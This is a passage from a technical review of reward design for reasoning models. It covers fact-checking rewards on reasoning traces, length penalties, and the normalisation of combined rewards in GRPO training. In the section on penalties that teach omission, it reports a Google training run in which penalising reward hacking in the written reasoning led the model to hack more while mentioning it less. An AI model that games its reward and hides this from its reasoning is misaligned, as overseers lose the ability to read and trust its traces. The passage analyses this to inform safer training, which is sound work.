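A fairer test compares FSPO with GRPO on the same data. On Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO did better on HaluEval and mathematics than both GRPO with only the correctness reward and GRPO with the sentence scores added to the reward but no sign reversal. Its responses were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, but their reasoning was more factual. This is good evidence that scoring sentences separately helps a model judge which answers are true, but weaker evidence about recall, since none of the three benchmarks measures how many obscure facts a model can produce.

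### KnowRL and the share of supported facts

KnowRL, the method by Ren and colleagues that checks the trace against stored knowledge, gives one score for the whole trace. The reward is

reward = format + answer + supported facts / all facts in the trace

The format term is 1 or −1. The answer term is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The fact term adds at most 1, and is 0 for a trace with no facts, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one in the same format.

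The answer scores alone give a break-even confidence of 2/3, but the fact term can move it. Let f be the share of supported facts in the trace if the model answers and g the share if it refuses. Answering has the higher expected reward when its probability of being right is above

(2 + g − f) / 3

If an attempt would have a fully supported reasoning trace and a refusal would state no facts, the break-even point falls to 1/3. In the opposite case it rises to 1, and answering never earns more reward than refusing. How cautious the model becomes therefore depends partly on what it writes before refusing.

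Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 300 questions each from SimpleQA and its Chinese equivalent. They also trained it with TruthRL, which scores only the answer. Their published rates correspond to these numbers of questions:

| Training | SimpleQA: correct, refused, wrong | Chinese SimpleQA: correct, refused, wrong |
|---|---|---|
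| None | 5, 61, 234 | 18, 77, 205 |
| TruthRL | 4, 113, 183 | 11, 109, 180 |
| KnowRL | 5, 122, 173 | 20, 105, 175 |

KnowRL reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA from 78% to 58%, but the number of correct answers stayed at five, so the whole improvement came from refusals. TruthRL achieved much the same without checking the reasoning trace. On the Chinese questions, KnowRL kept nine more correct answers than TruthRL. This is the best sign that rewarding facts in the reasoning helps, though with 300 questions the difference could be chance. On a second 7-billion-parameter model, Skywork-OR1, TruthRL gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than KnowRL (56% against 60%).

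This is a hard test for models that know almost none of the answers. A model with more stored facts might recall somewhat more with better traces. But a developer who wants fewer wrong answers from a small model can probably get most of the benefit from the answer score, without checking every fact in the trace.

### Checking the trace on long-form tasks

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of treating the reasoning trace when rewarding long answers: checking every claim in it, checking only a summary that the model wrote after reasoning, and ignoring it. Checking every claim helped when the model had a document to work from but lowered performance on LongFact, where it had none. It also took a lot of compute. They suspect that the checker misread tentative steps as final claims. For example, a model asked for another country's capital might reason correctly that "It could be Bamako,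 but that's in Mali", but a checker that extracts "the capital is Bamako" would mark the claim as false.

They adopted the summary for their main experiments, where its benefits were uneven. The table compares it with ignoring the trace.

| Test | MiMo-7B, ignored → summary | Qwen3-4B, ignored → summary |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, correct | 43.3% → 45.9% | 41.2% → 45.4% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 26.9% → 27.9% | 18.8% → 28.9% |
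| Biographies, correct claims | 32.7% → 27.2% | 52.2% → 75.7% |
| LongFact, correct claims | 90.5% → 91.2% | 96.2% → 97.3% |

Qwen3-4B improved greatly on biographies, where its answers also grew from 5.2 to 8.0 claims. But MiMo-7B got worse on the same test, and both models barely changed on LongFact. With opposite results on biographies and only 100 prompts in each long-form test, these findings don't give good reason to expect a general gain. Asking for a summary also changes what the model writes before its answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking the summary.

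### Penalties that teach a model to leave things out

Scoring a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative about what the model is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Figures for the run are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

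During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause of the decline. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other training.

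A penalty on false facts creates an incentive similar to that of Google's penalty on shortcuts. Under FSPO's scoring, "It might be Bamako" could count as contradicted and score −1, while "Let me think about the cities" would score 0. The policy could therefore raise its reward by leaving out doubtful candidates, even if it still gave the same wrong answer. The trace would look more accurate, but readers could no longer tell from it that the answer was a guess. It might also lose some of the related facts that help recall.

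This incentive remains when a bonus for supported facts replaces the penalty, as in KnowRL, because a bonus for one trace lowers the advantage of the others in its group. It is safer to base the reward on the final answer and use fact checks on the trace only for measurement. A developer who does reward the trace needs to track both the number of facts in it and the rate of wrong answers, because a trace can contain fewer errors just by containing fewer facts.

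## Penalising long reasoning

Most of the improvement in recall from reasoning comes from the first few hundred tokens, but reasoning models often write thousands. A length penalty can cut the excess, but some forms of it teach a model to stop reasoning altogether or to favour short wrong answers.

### Why reasoning grows during training

A correctness reward does not penalise length, so if another 2,000 tokens of checking make a right answer slightly more likely, training reinforces the checking. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used ordinary GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its responses grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. But on the harder problems of AIME 2024, an American competition, its responses shrank from 13,213 to 11,079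 tokens. One possible reason is that training cut off rollouts at 16,384 tokens, so the longest ones could never earn a reward.

A judge that scores long answers higher adds to the growth in length. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a preference model's scores, Qwen's AlpacaEval answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. Length can grow much less on factual questions, as it did in Ma and Hewitt's training on TriviaQA.

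GRPO's original loss also has a length bias. It averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group, which divides each answer's advantage by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer and −0.00025 in a 4,000-token answer, so the update discourages the long answer only a quarter as strongly per token. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones. The net bias towards long answers is therefore strongest on hard questions, where wrong answers outnumber right ones.

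Dr. GRPO (2025) and DAPO both remove this bias. They don't make correct answers shorter, and they also remove the extra push towards short correct answers.

Wrong answers tend to be longer. Liu and colleagues counted the reasoning steps of DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME 2024 and found an average of 245 in correct responses and 736 in wrong ones. Harder problems probably explain part of this gap, so the gap doesn't measure the bias.

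### The main forms of length penalty

In the table, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens, τ is a limit or target, and λ and α set the strength of the penalty.

| Form | Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | r if L ≤ τ, otherwise 0 | No pressure below the limit |
| Additive | r − λL | Shortens right and wrong answers alike |
| Gated | r − λrL | Shortens only correct answers |
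| Target | r − λ × distance between L and τ | Lengthens short answers as well as shortening long ones |
| Relative | r − λr × s((L − mean) / std) | Compares a correct answer with the other correct ones |
| Multiplicative | r / (1 + αL / mean) | Takes away a share of whatever the answer earned |

(The function s rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The relative formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and the multiplicative one uses the mean length of the whole group.)

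Most of these forms go back to three works from early 2025. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi k1.5 model with an additive term based on where a rollout's length lies between the shortest and longest in its group. For L1, Aggarwal and Welleck put a target length in the prompt and rewarded the model for meeting it. Arora and Zanette proposed the relative penalty in the table, which is also gated. Later methods differ mostly in how they set the target length or the strength of the penalty.

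### Penalties that reach wrong answers

If every rollout in a group is wrong, an ungated penalty can strongly reinforce the shortest. Suppose four wrong answers have 50, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is length / 40,000. The penalty is at most 0.1, but the advantages are 1.17, 0.52, −0.16 and −1.53. In a group with two right and two wrong answers and no penalty, each right answer would have an advantage of 1.00, so the 50-token wrong answer is reinforced more than those right answers would be. On a factual question, the shortest wrong answer is likely to be a bare guess.

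Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, point out a related ambiguity. Suppose a rollout earns one point for being correct and one for being short, and a group contains two rollouts. If one is long and wrong, the advantages are the same whether the other is short and wrong or short and correct, because they are divided by the group's standard deviation.

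Kimi k1.5's formula only partly solves the problem. It gives wrong answers no bonus for being short, but it still subtracts up to 0.5 from the longest, which gives shorter wrong answers in the group a relative advantage. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried this penalty, training collapsed, which they attribute to the lack of a gate. They also tested a plain additive penalty at several strengths, and each time the answers quickly got shorter and the task reward fell.

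The RecGPT-Mobile Team (2026) reports the most detailed controlled comparison in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*. They trained a model to predict a shopper's next search query from recent clicks and purchases. They started each reinforcement learning run from the same model and trained for the same length of time. The quality score combines agreement with the shopper's actual query, support in the shopper's behaviour and a judge model's rating.

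| Reward | Quality | Invalid outputs | Outputs with explicit reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Ungated additive penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Gated penalty above a fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Gated, with a budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
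| The same, with a self-adjusting strength | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
| Multiplicative, with rank protection | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

(The gate admits only outputs above a quality threshold. Rank protection limits the length penalty if it would put a clearly worse output above a better one.)

Under the ungated penalty, quality first rose to 72.8% while the median reasoning length fell to 6 tokens. With further training, the share of outputs with explicit reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality ended at 64.8%, slightly below the baseline.

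The collapsed model still wrote fluently, but its output was less grounded in the shopper's behaviour. It scored 0.81 for expression and 0.39 for grounding, while the model trained on quality alone scored 0.76 on both. When the reasoning had shrunk to a single token, deleting that token lowered quality by 11 points, but replacing it with a shuffled one changed almost nothing. The token therefore served only as a signal to start answering.

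The team introduced gating and the fixed budget together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. They also used the same evaluator for training and testing, which may inflate the results in the later rows. Neither point casts much doubt on the collapse, because it shows in the number of outputs with reasoning and in the rate of invalid outputs, which doesn't depend on the evaluator.

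### Correct answers that count as errors

Gating stops the reward from favouring wrong answers because they are short, but training can still discourage long correct answers. Suppose three correct answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, a fourth answer is wrong, and the gated penalty is length / 4,000. The rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the update discourages the longest correct answer as much as the wrong one.

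The table shows the advantages in this group under several penalties. The wrong answer's length, 3,000 tokens, affects only the row for GR³, the multiplicative method that Li, Lou and colleagues propose.

| Penalty | Correct, 1,000 | Correct, 2,000 | Correct, 4,000 | Wrong, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Gated, length / 4,000 | 1.35 | 0.58 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Gated, length / 9,000 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −1.62 |
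| GR³, α = 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.21 | −1.68 |
| Hard cut-off at 3,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, consider this the main reason length penalties reduce accuracy. They applied six published reward designs to an invented group of eight correct and two wrong answers. Every design gave at least one correct answer a negative advantage, and HAPO did so to six of the eight. Under ShorterBetter, which penalises the difference in length from the shortest correct answer, a correct answer of 6,400 tokens got an advantage of −2.53, while the two wrong answers got −0.35 and −0.28.

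A weaker penalty avoids the problem, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, derive how weak it has to be. The largest safe strength is

λ = share of wrong answers / (largest penalty − average penalty)

In the example, the share of wrong answers is 0.25, the largest penalty is 1 and the average penalty is 0.4375, so λ is 0.44. This reduces the penalty from length / 4,000 to length / 9,000 and gives the longest correct answer an advantage of exactly 0. The drawback is that λ falls to zero when every answer is correct, which removes the length penalty on easy questions, where a model could often save the most tokens.

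Li, Lou and colleagues argue that if nearly all the answers in a group are correct, some correct answers must get a negative advantage, however small the length penalty. Strictly, this holds only if all the answers are correct. If even one is wrong, a small enough penalty keeps every correct answer's reward at or above the group mean, as SmartThinker's formula shows.

GR³ protects correct answers of typical length, but not necessarily the longest ones. Before the main run, the developer tries several values of α and picks the largest at which a correct answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. For mathematics, this value was 0.33. At 1.0, the answers became much shorter but accuracy improved less, and values below 0.33 mostly added tokens.

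DRPO (Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization) compares the length of each correct answer only with that of other correct answers. It gives each one a weight proportional to exp((1 − L/C)/λ), where L is the answer's length and C is the maximum length, and scales the weights to average 1 over the correct answers. With C at 8,000 and λ at 0.5, the three correct answers above get weights of 1.33, 1.04 and 0.63. At λ = 0.1 they get 2.29, 0.66 and 0.05. The longest answer never gets a negative weight, though at λ = 0.1 it hardly counts. A separate term makes wrong answers less likely, whatever their length. However, DRPO replaces GRPO's objective, so a developer can't add it as another reward function.

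Training can discourage some correct answers without doing much harm to accuracy. In *HMPO*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave zero reward to every correct answer at or above the median length of the correct ones, which is at least half of them. The model lost little accuracy, but they trained it for only a short time.

### Small differences in length

When every answer in a group is correct, even tiny differences in length penalty produce large advantages. Four correct answers with penalties of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the penalty is length / 10,000, these answers are 1,000 to 1,300 tokens long. The shortest answer is only 300 tokens shorter than the longest, yet it is reinforced more than a correct answer in a group that is half right and half wrong.

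Weakening the penalty doesn't help. This probably explains an odd result in DRPO's experiments with ALP, a method that penalises length more on questions the model usually gets right. Li, Chen and colleagues set ALP's penalty weight to one ten-millionth per token, so even an answer at the 8,000-token limit lost at most 0.0008 in reward. The published efficiency scores imply that the 7-billion-parameter model was still at least 16% less accurate than when trained without a penalty.

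Arora and Zanette's formula can magnify small differences a second time, because it also divides by the standard deviation of the lengths. On easy questions the correct answers have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens can bring a large penalty. Li, Lou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way. After 800 steps it scored 60.5% or 76.0% on MATH-500, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 87.2% without a penalty. Its score on the harder AIME 2024 problems did not fall. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one line of reasoning and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

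The original method is less prone to this because its algorithm subtracts the other rollouts' average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. When Li, Chen and colleagues ran it in that form on a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut tokens by 38% and accuracy by 7.1%, which is still a poor trade-off.

Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation avoids the problem. If that standard deviation is 0.4, the four correct answers with penalties of 0.10 to 0.13 get advantages between −0.04 and 0.04.

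### Choosing the target

A fixed length target does not account for how hard the question is. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter L1 model used 1,607 tokens on school mathematics and 2,881 on AIME 2024, while the model without length training used 2,533 and 17,418. L1 saved many tokens on hard problems but used more than twice as many as some rival models on easy ones. A two-sided target rewards a model for padding an answer that is already complete, so it makes more sense to penalise only the excess. When Hu and colleagues tested both versions, penalising only answers above the target gave 61.9% accuracy with 5,169 tokens, while penalising answers on either side of it gave 60.2% with 5,530.

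The length target for each question can come from its group of rollouts. ShorterBetter uses the length of the shortest correct answer, though that answer may be a lucky guess. In the same tests, its 1.5-billion-parameter model used 77% fewer tokens than the original, but accuracy fell from 60.7% to 52.3%.

SmartThinker estimates the length at which an answer is most likely to be right. It treats the lengths of all rollouts and of the correct ones as two bell curves, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the correct answers vary less, the best length is

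(σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

For example, if all rollouts average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the correct ones average 2,500 with a standard deviation of 800, the target is about 1,610 tokens. This is well below both averages because accuracy is still rising at those lengths as answers get shorter. Eight rollouts are very few for estimating two variances, so the method keeps the target between the lengths of the shortest and longest rollouts in the group. If correct answers tend to be longer, the target rises and the penalty can disappear.

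HMPO sets its length budget b to the median length of the correct rollouts. A correct answer of length L < b gets a reward of cos(πL/2b) + 0.8, capped at 1, and every other answer gets 0. A correct answer therefore gets the full reward below 87% of the budget, 0.8 just under the budget, and 0 at the budget.

This rule has a serious drawback for recall. If only one rollout in a group is correct, it is its own median and scores 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. HMPO samples ten rollouts per question, so for a fact that the model produces in 5% of its attempts, 79% of the groups with any correct answer have exactly one. The rule therefore discards most of the signal on the facts that most need reinforcing.

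Targets based on the group also keep tightening, because the median falls as the answers shorten. In HMPO's training runs, the average response shrank from about 16,000 tokens to 4,000 without levelling off. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held until step 16 and dropped sharply after step 20. But a fixed cut-off stops pushing answers to be shorter once they fit. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a budget of 12,000 tokens saved only 12%, because many answers were already below it.

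### The hard cut-off and the training algorithm

The cut-off is the crudest penalty, and it works badly under ordinary GRPO. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens, it scored 32.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0% with no limit.

Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to the algorithm rather than the penalty. Their method, DLER, combines a limit of 4,000 tokens with three changes to GRPO. Normalising over the whole batch recovered about 3 points of accuracy. Raising the upper clip limit kept more words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the updates. These words often start a new line of reasoning, and the usual limit tends to exclude them. Discarding groups whose responses all received the same reward stopped easy questions from dominating the batch. Without this step, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

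With these changes in place, Liu and colleagues tried several more elaborate penalties, including L1's. Each gave a different balance of accuracy and length, but none was clearly better than the simple cut-off on both. The cut-off also reduces the compute needed for training, because generation can stop at the limit. Lowering the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions the model usually gets right saved another 15% at 1.5 billion parameters, with almost no change in accuracy.

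Zhao and colleagues simplify this further by keeping the cut-off but dropping the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. The method then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers that are both correct and short enough. It leaves out wrong answers and correct answers that are too long, so the update doesn't actively discourage either. The simplification also roughly halved memory use and the time per training step.

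### Accuracy and token savings

The table gives average accuracy and average response length on each paper's tests. The papers use different sets of problems, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Model | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLER | R1-Distill 1.5B | 51.7% → 56.7% | 10,499 → 2,466 |
| DLER | R1-Distill 7B | 68.0% → 69.7% | 7,747 → 2,405 |
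| DLER | Nemotron 8B | 73.4% → 73.4% | 5,996 → 2,735 |
| On-policy fine-tuning | R1-Distill 1.5B | 59.0% → 59.9% | 10,178 → 2,186 |
| On-policy fine-tuning | R1-Distill 7B | 73.3% → 72.8% | 8,199 → 2,454 |
| DRPO | R1-Distill 7B | 73.3% → 71.4% | 3,053 → 1,502 |
| GR³ | R1-Distill 1.5B | 52.1% → 62.2% | 11,770 → 5,721 |
| GR³ | R1-Distill 7B | 68.4% → 73.5% | 9,406 → 5,340 |
| SmartThinker | R1-Distill 1.5B | 60.7% → 61.9% | 9,980 → 5,169 |
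| SmartThinker | Qwen3 4B | 88.5% → 89.0% | 13,040 → 7,747 |
| SmartThinker | R1-Distill 7B | 73.1% → 74.5% | 8,463 → 5,382 |
| HMPO | Qwen3.5 9B | 82.8% → 82.8% | 23,065 → 12,447 |
| HMPO | Qwen3.5 35B | 86.2% → 85.5% | 16,863 → 9,698 |
| HMPO | Qwen3.5 122B | 88.2% → 88.1% | 13,880 → 11,187 |

(R1-Distill models are small Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1.)

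In most rows, "before" means before any of this training, so the gains include the benefit of extra mathematics training. DRPO's row is a stricter comparison between two runs of the same algorithm, with and without the length term. The term halved the number of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Li, Lou and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model without a penalty. It reached 71.1% with 8,970 tokens, so GR³ produced higher accuracy as well as shorter traces. They suggest that a shorter trace concentrates the reward on the steps that matter. Shorter traces are also more likely to finish before the test's token limit, which would raise accuracy on long mathematics problems but do little for recall.

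Shortening responses can reduce accuracy on the hardest problems even when average accuracy doesn't change. Nemotron's average didn't change under DLER, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by taking the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model still used 46% fewer tokens than the original. Li, Chen and colleagues likewise found that shortening reduced accuracy more on harder problems. On school mathematics, DRPO cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 969 to 261 tokens, and the model lost only 0.6% of its accuracy.

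Results also vary between laboratories. Liu and colleagues report that DLER barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, with 55.6% after training and 55.4% before. Li, Lou and colleagues measured 49.5% for the released model and 52.4% for the original. The contest has only 30 problems, so neither difference means much by itself. In the same retest, DLER's model scored higher than the original on two easier benchmarks.

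Rival methods did much worse when Zheng and colleagues rebuilt them on newer models. ThinkPrune, which tightens a length limit over several rounds, reduced Qwen3.5-9B's token use by 64% and its accuracy by 7 points. Thinkless, which trains a model to choose between long and short reasoning, settled into the short mode within ten training steps. Its responses averaged 711 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 10.5%. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this to damage from Thinkless's supervised stage, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

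### From mathematics to factual questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. DLER, DRPO, SmartThinker, HMPO and on-policy fine-tuning all used mathematics for their main training runs. DRPO also trained on logic puzzles, where it cut responses by a third with no loss in performance, and GR³ also trained on code and chat. None of these papers tests whether a model can still recall an obscure name or date without help.

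The closest result is SmartThinker's on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.0% to 46.5% with 41% fewer tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 80.8% to 81.1% with 27% fewer. HMPO's scores on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, changed by a point or less at all three model sizes, with 17% to 34% fewer tokens. These results are encouraging, but both tests list possible answers, which helps a model that has stored a fact but can't recall it unaided. A length penalty could therefore damage recall without options and leave both scores unchanged.

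Trace lengths also differ. A limit of 4,000 tokens is strict for competition problems but would almost never affect a TriviaQA trace of about 100 tokens. Methods that compare rollouts with each other would still push the model to shorten such a trace, even though little of it can be cut and its reasoning helps the model recall the answer.

For recall, the safest choice seems to be a cut-off or a gated penalty on tokens above a fixed limit, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The developer can start with a limit that about 95% of the model's correct answers to factual questions already meet, then lower it in steps. At each step, the developer needs to measure accuracy on obscure facts separately, because reasoning helps most with these and a loss there would barely change the average.

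## Combining the three terms in one reward

Two of the three terms favour saying less. The penalty for invented content is zero for an answer that makes no claims, and the length penalty is smallest for a very short response. Only the recall term favours saying more. A model trained on the sum therefore tends to become more cautious than one would expect from the scores for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

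### Abstaining is also the shortest answer

Take rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which have a break-even confidence of 0.50. Now subtract 0.4 times the relative length, which is the number of tokens as a share of the limit. Suppose an attempt, including its reasoning, uses 0.75 of the limit and an abstention uses 0.05. If the attempt has probability p of being right, the expected rewards are

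answering: p − (1 − p) − 0.4 × 0.75 = 2p − 1.30

abstaining: 0 − 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.02

Answering now earns a higher average reward than abstaining only when p is above 0.64. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, an attempt earns 0.7p − (1 − p) on average and an abstention earns 0, so the break-even p is 0.59. Restricting the penalty this way raises the break-even point by less, but still reduces the reward for a correct answer.

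| Length term | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Penalty on every rollout | 0.64 |
| Penalty on correct answers only | 0.59 |
| Bonus of 0.4 for correct answers within the limit | 0.42 |
| Penalty on correct answers, centred on their average | 0.50 |

(These figures are worked examples based on the reward formula, not results from training.)

The last row uses a method from Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), *Learning When to Stop*. They compare the length of each correct answer with the average for the correct answers in its group, so the short ones gain in total exactly what the long ones lose. They wanted to stop the model from trading accuracy for brevity on mathematics problems. On factual questions, centring the lengths this way also keeps the average reward for an attempt, and therefore the break-even, unchanged.

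A shift from 0.50 to 0.64 could make training collapse into abstention. The two models that Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG with documents initially got 53% and 56% of their attempts right, and neither collapsed under rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Both rates are below 0.59, so even the gated penalty might have changed the outcome.

A developer can cancel the shift by lowering the abstention reward to −0.28 if the penalty applies to every rollout, or to −0.15 if it is gated, but the correction needed changes as the reasoning gets shorter. With the penalty on every rollout and an abstention reward of −0.28, the break-even falls to 0.40 if attempts shrink from 0.75 of the limit to 0.25, and the model starts to guess.

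The ungated penalty also encourages the model to abstain without trying to recall the answer. The penalty is as large for an abstention after full reasoning as for an attempt, but almost zero for an immediate abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes a similar bias, which it calls "lazy refusal", in models that use a search engine. These models favor refusing because it is much easier than a multi-step search.

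On long answers, the length penalty can instead discourage coverage. The penalty that Li and colleagues use in KLCF subtracts about 0.0008 for each token past 850. If the earlier answer with 6 of 11 checklist facts were that long, adding another correct fact would raise the weighted coverage and precision terms by 0.027 in total. Ignoring any change in the truthfulness term, the added fact would increase the reward only if the model stated it in fewer than about 33 tokens. Applying the length penalty only to the reasoning trace avoids this problem.

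### Why a term's weight can differ from its influence

A term affects a GRPO update only if it varies within the group. In the earlier Burkina Faso group, the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the two attempts have a relative length of 0.75 and the two abstentions 0.05, the length penalty has a standard deviation of 0.14, about a fifth as large. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes this as a general bias in GRPO towards rewards with high variance.

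Ning and colleagues' settings are an extreme example. They penalised length only when every answer in a group was correct, with a coefficient of just 0.0001. Nothing else varied in those groups, so dividing by the group's standard deviation largely cancels the coefficient, unless the small constant that software adds to the denominator is of similar size. One version of their 1-billion-parameter model used 53% fewer reasoning tokens after training and was just as accurate. Another used 62% fewer but lost 3.3 points of accuracy. (The models reasoned by feeding their internal states back in as input instead of writing words, and the counts were very low, falling from 8 tokens to 3.8 in the first version.)

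Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effect of the coefficient. The models did household tasks in a text-based environment and earned 10 for success, 0 for failure, and a small reward for predicting their next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, the prediction reward could dominate the differences between rollouts. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward, and all three runs collapsed. The models became very good at predicting their observations, but their success rates ended at 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to what it was in training without the prediction reward.

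Wang didn't test length penalties, but the same algebra applies to any small term that is the main source of variation in a group. Reducing the weight of an ungated length penalty would therefore barely help on obscure facts, where many groups contain no correct answer.

A model can also satisfy some terms faster than others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness initially fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

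### Normalising the sum or each reward separately

Adding the rewards before normalising them can hide important differences between rollouts. In the earlier example of a group with one long wrong answer, the other rollout gets an advantage of 1 whether it is short but wrong or short and correct.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the total over the batch. Before the batch normalisation, the better rollout gets an advantage of 1 if it earns one point and 2 if it earns both. Weights have a more predictable effect because they multiply the normalised values. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses GDPO because two opposing rewards can nearly cancel when summed. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 but loses 0.95 for its length, and a short wrong answer earns 0, ordinary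 GRPO scales up the remaining difference of 0.05 until it produces as large an advantage as a big difference would.

But separate normalisation can make the abstention problem worse. The table shows the advantages in the Burkina Faso group with the ungated penalty of 0.4 times relative length, and leaves out GDPO's final batch step.

| Method | Correct | Each abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
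| Correctness reward only | 1.41 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| Add, then normalise | 1.19 | 0.19 | −1.58 |
| Normalise separately, equal weights | 0.41 | 1.00 | −2.41 |
| Normalise separately, length weight 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.20 | −1.61 |

With equal weights, training reinforces the abstentions more than the correct answer. Normalising the length term cancels its original coefficient of 0.4. A weight of 0.2 after normalisation gives roughly the same result as the original sum.

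Gating the length penalty on correctness doesn't solve this by itself, because the one correct rollout in the group is then the only one penalized. With equal weights, its total advantage is −0.32, below the 0.58 for each abstention. A bonus for answers that are both correct and short avoids this problem, but it also gives the abstentions a negative advantage. That may be acceptable in mathematics, where models are usually expected to attempt every problem, but on factual questions it encourages guessing.

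Liu and colleagues used such a bonus in a second set of experiments with the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
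| GDPO, length reward for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

(The last column is calculated from the published scores.)

Only the combination of gating and separate normalisation improved on the original model's AIME accuracy. The differences are uncertain because the test is small, but the same combination also had the best average. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect with the gated reward, where lowering it from 1 to 0.25 gradually increased the share of overlong answers.

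A simpler option is to keep the sum and drop the division by the standard deviation, which fixed the problem in Wang's models. Liu and colleagues found a drawback when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Without the division, none of the five runs learned the format, and 0% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the format signal was probably too weak without the division. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small terms, whether or not the developer wants the model to pursue them.

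Separate normalisation also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the minimum error of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the minimum error. Normalising the length term separately therefore brings back the problem of trivial differences in length.

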